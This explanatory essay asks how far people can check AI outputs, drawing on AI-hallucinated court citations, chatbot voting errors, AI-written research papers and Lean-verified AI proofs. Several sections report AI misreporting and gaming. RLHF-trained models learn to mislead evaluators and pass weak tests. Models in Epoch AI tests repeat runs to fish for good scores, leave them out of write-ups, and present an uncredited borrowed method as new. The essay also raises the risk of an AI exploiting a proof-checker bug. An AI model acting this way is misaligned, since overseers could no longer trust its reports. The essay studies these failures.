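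Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. But the number of new cases fell during 2026:

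| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, up to 23 November | 117 |

If cases continue at the same rate, the fourth quarter will end with about 200 cases, though late additions could raise that number. Charlotin told Robert that the drop was largely due to better AI models and tools, and that there were not that many cases, all things considered.

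Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a judgment. But Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor also cited a nonexistent case. The newspaper understood that the case had come from an AI answer during an internet search.

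Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reports that fabricated citations are the most frequent type of error in such cases, but that there are also many misrepresented precedents and false quotations. These figures don't show what share of all AI errors in legal documents is easy to catch. Charlotin says the database tracks only the fake citations that come up in court decisions. An opponent or a judge will notice a case that doesn't exist much more easily than a slightly wrong account of a real one, so invented cases are more likely to be counted.

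The penalties can be far greater than the cost of checking. Charlotin records a Mississippi case from December 2025 involving one fabricated authority and three misrepresented ones. The court disqualified the lawyer, imposed a monetary sanction and required an audit of all past filings. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes an insurance case in which a judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

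Some lawyers skip the check because they think software has already done it. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes eight court filings by outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm that cited nonexistent authorities. The lawyer who had used the AI tool wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's legal database and checked citations itself. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% even in tools that do search a legal database.

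Lawyers who are warned about errors in an AI-written brief may still not check it properly. In a Delaware case that Brinsa (2026) discusses in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations, and the next day filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. In June 2026 Masnick reported that lawyers for an American campaign group had been caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that cited more fake cases.

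In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. A university researcher had noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist, including a book credited to a colleague. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version listed 127 sources instead of 141. Looking up all 141 at two minutes each would have taken less than five hours. Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations, but checking that claim would take much longer.

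### Answers to voters' questions

An answer about how to vote is short, and voters can usually check it against an official source in a few minutes. The Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots on voters' questions before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American public radio network NPR.

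Some errors were more serious than others. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. For one Michigan congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. But the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web.

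The test measured the chatbots' errors, not how many voters were misled by them. Still, it shows why a user might skip an easy check. A wrong deadline looks just like a right one, and someone who finds the first few answers correct may stop checking the rest. A voter who discovers the error after the deadline has passed can no longer register.

### How accurately readers judge AI answers

Controlled studies can measure how often readers accept wrong answers, because the researchers know the right ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early experiment of this kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

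Wen and colleagues compared people's judgements of models' work before and after training, sampling 250 questions for each of two tasks. Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. The model gave an argument for the answer it chose. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. For the passage questions, the researchers tried one training reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on the general preferences of chatbot users.

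| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong judgements before training | Wrong judgements after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers barely became more correct, but people approved of them more often. With the first reward, readers did worse than chance. When the answer was wrong, the share of readers who accepted it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make arguments with subtle errors.

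The programming result shows how training can target a reader's method of checking. In a pilot study, participants wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore approximated human approval by rewarding the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote partly wrong programs that still passed the participants' tests. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

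People with enough time could have checked the wrong answers about passages. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The participants had about three minutes. The researchers knew the right answers because three to five people had read each passage without a time limit. The models in the study are also very small and old by 2026 standards. But busy people often judge documents under similar time limits, and developers still use human ratings in training.

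Professionals have made similar mistakes in their own fields. In 2023, researchers chose a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong and gave it to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right recommendation, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. In a simulation published in 2025, 20 primary care doctors replied to patients' messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Participants in both experiments had the information they needed, so these were also failures to check something they could have checked.

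Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their work still needs review. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged AI outputs by the standard Epoch AI applies to its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

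A reviewer may still have more than 35% of the work left. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that a person still has to evaluate the output and fix each mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test in which none of six models met the standard, including the two newer ones in the title. Epoch AI had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

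### What experts needed to judge AI-written research

Research papers contain nearly all of these kinds of claim, from references that anyone can look up to a judgement about whether the work matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Conference reviewers often disagree, so the researchers asked better-prepared reviewers, the people who had written the original papers, to review the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

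Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credits for running experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They rated their confidence in these decisions at 4 and 5 out of 5.

Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, an easily spotted fault that would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review. The more important faults took expertise to see. One agent had to design a detector that would warn users when new data differed from the data a model was suited to. After several ideas failed, it argued that no such detector based on the model's internal workings could exist. The agent had tested only a few candidates, so the reviewer called this universal claim "a huge leap" and compared it to a proof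 by example. He also judged that the paper largely repeated earlier research, which only someone who knew that research could have recognised.

The other reviewer found that the agent had apparently picked its examples by hand and that its "dense and heavily hedged" writing often hid what it had done. Hedging makes false statements less likely, but it can make a document slower to check, because the reader first has to work out what the claims are.

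These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say that such grading takes experts days. An agent can produce a paper in less than a week, so reviewing one in detail can take about as long as producing it. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, which could have made them harsher. Two papers are too few to show how often AI research fails, but the study gives a good idea of what careful review requires.

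AI critics found many of the same problems in the papers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An outside AI tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited those recommendations in their final reports. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewer could tell good research from bad or would have rejected every paper.

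Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their final papers. Epoch AI did find such problems in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models, each given 3,000 GPU hours, tried to invent a training technique better than an existing one. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a technique recently published by people that neither model had seen.

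Neither model came close, but both submitted misleading write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which raises the odds of getting a good score by chance. Suppose a useless method's scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will then average about 1.5 points above the method's true level, and a reader who sees only that score may mistake the difference for progress. Claude Fable 5 privately described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its own.

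GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, so even a careful reader could not have found them. The researchers found them by reading the models' transcripts. Sol's method also made training much slower, so the researchers had to compare the methods after similar amounts of training time. On a generous assessment, Sol had achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. This fell to 15% after the researchers adjusted for time and excluded the repeated runs.

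Some errors in AI-written research are probably honest misunderstandings, but reviewers may still need more than the finished text to find them. In the test of Epoch AI's own work, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but gave the models too few tokens to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported this as a key finding about what the models could do, when it had caused the failures itself. Anyone could have worked this out from the settings and the empty answers, but not from the headline figure alone.

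Originality is also hard to judge from a write-up. Owen and Bye also asked GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, to invent a training technique. The model got the highest score in the test with a method based on part of SDPO, but didn't mention SDPO in its write-up. The researchers could see that it had searched the code for "SDPO" while it worked. A reader who had only the write-up and had never heard of SDPO might have credited the model with inventing the method.

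## Machine-checked mathematics as a test of the argument, up to December 2026

The experts who reviewed the AI agents' research papers had to follow every argument themselves. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can do almost all of the checking. During 2026, AIs wrote such proofs for some of the most famous theorems and open problems in mathematics. Several of these proofs were entirely new to the people who received them, so they are a good test of whether a valuable output must contain something its users can't check.

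### How Lean checks a proof

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the proof assistant Lean as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. A proof term is a piece of data that serves as a certificate for a statement, and the kernel is the program that accepts or rejects it. *Lean (proof assistant)* uses a short example, a proof that "p and q" implies "q and p". One way to write it is:

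```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. The symbol ∧ means "and", p and q can be any propositions, and h stands for a proof of "p and q", which the theorem takes as given. The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair, made up of a proof of p and a proof of q. The kernel checks the second line like this:

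1. Since h is a proof of "p and q", its left part, h.left, is a proof of p and its right part, h.right, is a proof of q.
2. The second line has to supply a proof of "q and p", which is a pair with a proof of q first and a proof of p second.
3. It supplies h.right and then h.left. Both fit, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

If the author had written h.left and then h.right, the kernel would have rejected the theorem, because h.left is a proof of p where a proof of q was needed. Longer proofs need more kinds of step, but checking them never requires judging whether an idea is plausible or an author is honest.

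How the author found the proof doesn't matter either. Lean has a command called `grind` that can prove this theorem automatically, and a bug in `grind` couldn't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever `grind` produces. *A Machine-Checked Proof that Gardam's Ã₂ Lattice Does Not Have Unique Products* (2026) uses a search program that nobody has verified, but the theorem depends only on the data the program generated, which Lean checks again. An AI that writes proofs doesn't need to be verified either, because Lean checks the proofs.

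The kernel itself can have bugs, and AI has made this more pressing. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel, which had two rounds of bug reports in August 2026. Some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

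Users can protect themselves by running a proof through several kernels written by different people, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. Breitner also supervised Claude in writing a new kernel, con-leche, together with a proof that its checking method is consistent. This removes mistakes in programming the kernel, but not bugs in the compiler that turns the kernel into a running program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language with a different compiler. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, in about 100 seconds.

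### Checking by a community

Mathematicians traditionally check proofs by reading them. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that people come to trust a theorem through a social process. The author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians simplify, generalise and use it, and mistakes tend to be found along the way. The three thought formal verifications of programs could never play the same role, partly because nobody would want to read them and partly because real programs keep changing and have complicated specifications.

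Leslie Lamport replied in the same journal that year. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor*, he credits the paper with some excellent observations. But he complains that it presented a choice between ignoring verification altogether and pursuing an unrealistic version that only verification's most naive supporters wanted.

The social process of checking a proof can take a long time even when everybody is paying attention. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent about a year repairing it. The correct proof was published in May 1995 and ran to 129 pages. Most theorems get far less scrutiny. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) points out that no researcher can verify every result, so mathematicians have to trust each other's work.

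### Two old theorems

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents proved it in Lean in 11 days, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true, but they had no proof that a computer could check and had expected to wait years for one.

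The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that agents usually reviewed each statement before other agents tried to prove it. The reviewers sometimes made mistakes. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The agent that had approved it rechecked its argument and found that it had cancelled something that can't always be cancelled, which is like dividing by a number that could be zero. A false lemma can waste time, but it can't become part of the finished proof, because Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof of it.

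Over the next two days the team rebuilt the whole proof from source. They then ran two outside tools on the released files. One was an independently written kernel, and the other confirmed that the statement matched a short reference file and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A clean rebuild takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores, or about 2% of the time the agents took. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a bigger machine. A verifier based on the PCP theorem would have to read only a few bits and would not have needed 96 cores, though a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) commented that Lean had made the theorem obsolete for checking proofs.

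The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the pieces that make up all finite groups. According to the theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math reports that its staff and dozens of AI agents formalised the theorem in 24 days, using 43.1 million lines of Lean.

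Readers learned something new from this proof, because it exposed errors in the published one. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom had to resolve 34 that were more noteworthy. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) describes the most serious. The 1986 proof of a key part of the classification depended on a false assertion, to which Axiom found counterexamples. Axiom then proved that part differently, so the classification still stands.

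The error had survived for 40 years in one of the best-known proofs in mathematics, but mathematicians had been right about the theorem. This gives some support to De Millo and colleagues' view that confidence comes from more than one written proof. The case also shows how an AI's output can help people check each other's work. Group theorists can confirm that the 1986 assertion was false by examining a counterexample, without reading the 43 million lines.

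### Problems that nobody had solved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

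That same day the mathematician Tao (2026) wrote about similar results by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster for several equations, including Euler's, which leave out friction within the fluid. Their method repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow. The slower motion underneath amplifies each set of ripples until it dominates the flow, and then the next set follows. Lean had checked these proofs too, but Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments so that other people could read them, and had to publish before they were ready.

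In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for Euler's equations. Each claim is existential, so a single flow that blows up proves it. Simulating the flow can't confirm the claim, because a simulation is only approximate and can't distinguish an infinite speed from a very large one. For Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one exists close to it. Lean checked the proof.

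Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks that month's results by how well people had "digested" them. The Euler proof was readable. The general strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof was clear, but the paper still needed work to become a properly written proof. Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, ranked last. An internal AI model had generated it, and it existed only as an enormous Lean file.

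Most mathematicians already thought the Riemann hypothesis was true, so few were surprised by the answer. They wanted the proof, but couldn't read it when it arrived. Breitner describes how people rushed to check it and turned to con-leche, the kernel he had just created. This let them confirm the theorem while they were still trying to understand the proof. Tao expected that understanding it would take some time.

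The size of OpenAI's October 2026 release made it harder for people to deal with. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code. This is what one would expect if Lean catches such errors, but it is weak evidence, because a single error placed at random would more likely than not have fallen among the 55% without code.

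*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Five weeks later, Xena reported that for many of the papers, nobody had yet run all the tests needed to say that Lean had confirmed the result. The tests were available to anyone, and Xena had no reason to expect any to fail.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

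The most important of those tests is to read the formal statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for any natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of this version, although it does accept it as a statement.

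A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can be easy to prove. Suppose somebody wrote that no three odd numbers satisfy Fermat's equation. This is easy to prove because two odd numbers add up to an even one. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement would notice that it wasn't Fermat's Last Theorem.

The Lean code that came with OpenAI's papers also left out some of the main results, though OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Xena counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might assume Lean had checked the main result.

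Authors can prevent this by listing exactly what Lean checked. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has such a list in an appendix. Lean checked the main theorem as stated. The unchecked parts include a claim about probabilities and some explicit constants. A referee can use the list to decide what to read.

How much people have to read depends on the theorem. People have already reviewed Mathlib's definitions carefully, so the table counts only material outside Mathlib.

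| Statement | Lines to read |
| --- | --- |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 |
| The Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry when Xena described its formal statement | over 10,000 |

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also defines many advanced concepts, but people don't have to check those definitions. If one were wrong, the intermediate theorems might not mean what their names suggest, but the final theorem would still be about whole numbers and powers. In the classification, however, the definitions are part of the statement, since the theorem means nothing unless the list contains the right groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

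Xena says that by far the strongest evidence for those definitions is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. The reasoning is that if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean would not have accepted a proof. However, a definition loose enough to let in extra groups could still pass this test. The statement that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true, but weaker.

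At 100 lines an hour, a specialist could read the 5,600 lines in 56 hours. Reading all 43.1 million lines at that rate would take more than 200 working years. Lean has therefore removed nearly all the reading, and people have simply not yet done the rest. More such work may be coming. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome the idea of a large formal library but are deeply concerned by calls to build it as quickly as possible. They expect that building it poorly would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

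Checking that a Lean statement matches the intended claim is easier for the person who thought of the claim. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. They know what they meant, although they may still need help to read the Lean version.

### What a theorem implies

People may not learn what they most want to know from a correct theorem. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate. Engineers and forecasters already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do. Tao thought the problem was valuable mainly as a source of new ideas, and worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil that value. Lean can confirm that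 a proof is correct, but mathematicians have to find out for themselves whether it contains an idea they can use elsewhere.

More depended on the results about lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Some new encryption systems, which cryptographers hope will resist quantum computers, rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in a lattice. An internal Claude model had found a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, along with results that support the security of other systems. Lean checked the proofs, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026).

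The main theorem says that the attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. That phrase alone doesn't tell a bank whether its encryption is safe. For example, running times of the form *n* to the power *c* × log₂ *n* are all quasi-polynomial, whatever the constant *c*. If *n* is 1,024, they differ as follows:

| *c* | Steps |
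| --- | --- |
| 10 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| 1/2 | 2⁵⁰ |

Nobody could carry out the first attack. The last would take about 13 days at a billion steps a second. These figures are invented and are not those of Anthropic's attack. Somebody also has to work out whether the problem in the theorem is the one a given encryption system relies on.

In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the two US standards based on lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

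Other experts can check the panel's finding about the present attack fairly easily by comparing the theorem with the standards. The panel's advice also depends on how much such attacks will improve. Proving that ML-KEM is secure would require showing that no fast attack exists, and nobody knows how to do that.

### An AI's ideas checked by people

Mathematicians can also check an AI's work without a proof assistant. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable needed to join two towns. The algorithm finds one without making random choices and in linear time, meaning in a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links. Theorists had wanted for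 decades to know whether this was possible.

The authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the authors verified, simplified and clarified what it produced. OpenAI introduced the model that same month, so the work took them a few weeks at most, unless they had early access.

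Anyone who runs the new algorithm can easily check its answer, because programmers have been able to check in linear time whether a given tree has the lowest total weight since the early 1990s. But the paper's main claim is that the algorithm runs in linear time on every possible network, which no number of trials could establish. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they could prove was as fast as any other of its kind, up to a constant factor, but they couldn't say how fast that was. The new result implies that their method also runs in linear time, so people could have been running a linear-time algorithm for 24 years without learning this from its results.

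Three experts confirmed ideas that specialists had failed to find for decades. Their check was less reliable than Lean's, since careful readers do miss errors, as the 1986 proof about unbalanced groups shows. But they also simplified the argument, which made it easier for the next reader to check. De Millo and colleagues thought mathematicians' confidence came from this kind of checking and simplifying, which had barely begun for the Riemann proof.

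### Which meaning of "cannot check" survives

If "cannot check" means that checking takes as much work as producing the output, these cases refute the argument as it applies to exactly stated theorems. A computer can recheck in six hours what dozens of agents took 11 days to write, and a person only has to read one line. Fermat's Last Theorem is also a universal claim, the kind that seemed least likely to have a practical check. But Lean can only check a theorem once somebody has found a proof, so it can't confirm a theorem that an AI is right about but can't prove.

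The Riemann proof is the clearest counterexample to the inference that new content must be uncheckable. The proof was new to mathematicians and they couldn't follow it, but they could confirm it with Lean without trusting the model that wrote it. They did have to trust Lean, which people began developing in 2013 and can test on theorems they already understand.

Some doubt remains, as it does after any check, because several kernels could share a bug and people can misread a statement.

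The argument is stronger if "cannot check" means that users can't check every property that matters to them, or can't do so before they have to act. Some of what remains unchecked could still be checked. For example, a specialist could read the 5,600 lines of definitions in a couple of weeks. The future security of an encryption standard is harder to check. Governments and companies have to choose a standard now for data that must stay secret for decades, and neither Lean nor a panel of cryptographers can confirm that nobody will find a better attack in that time.
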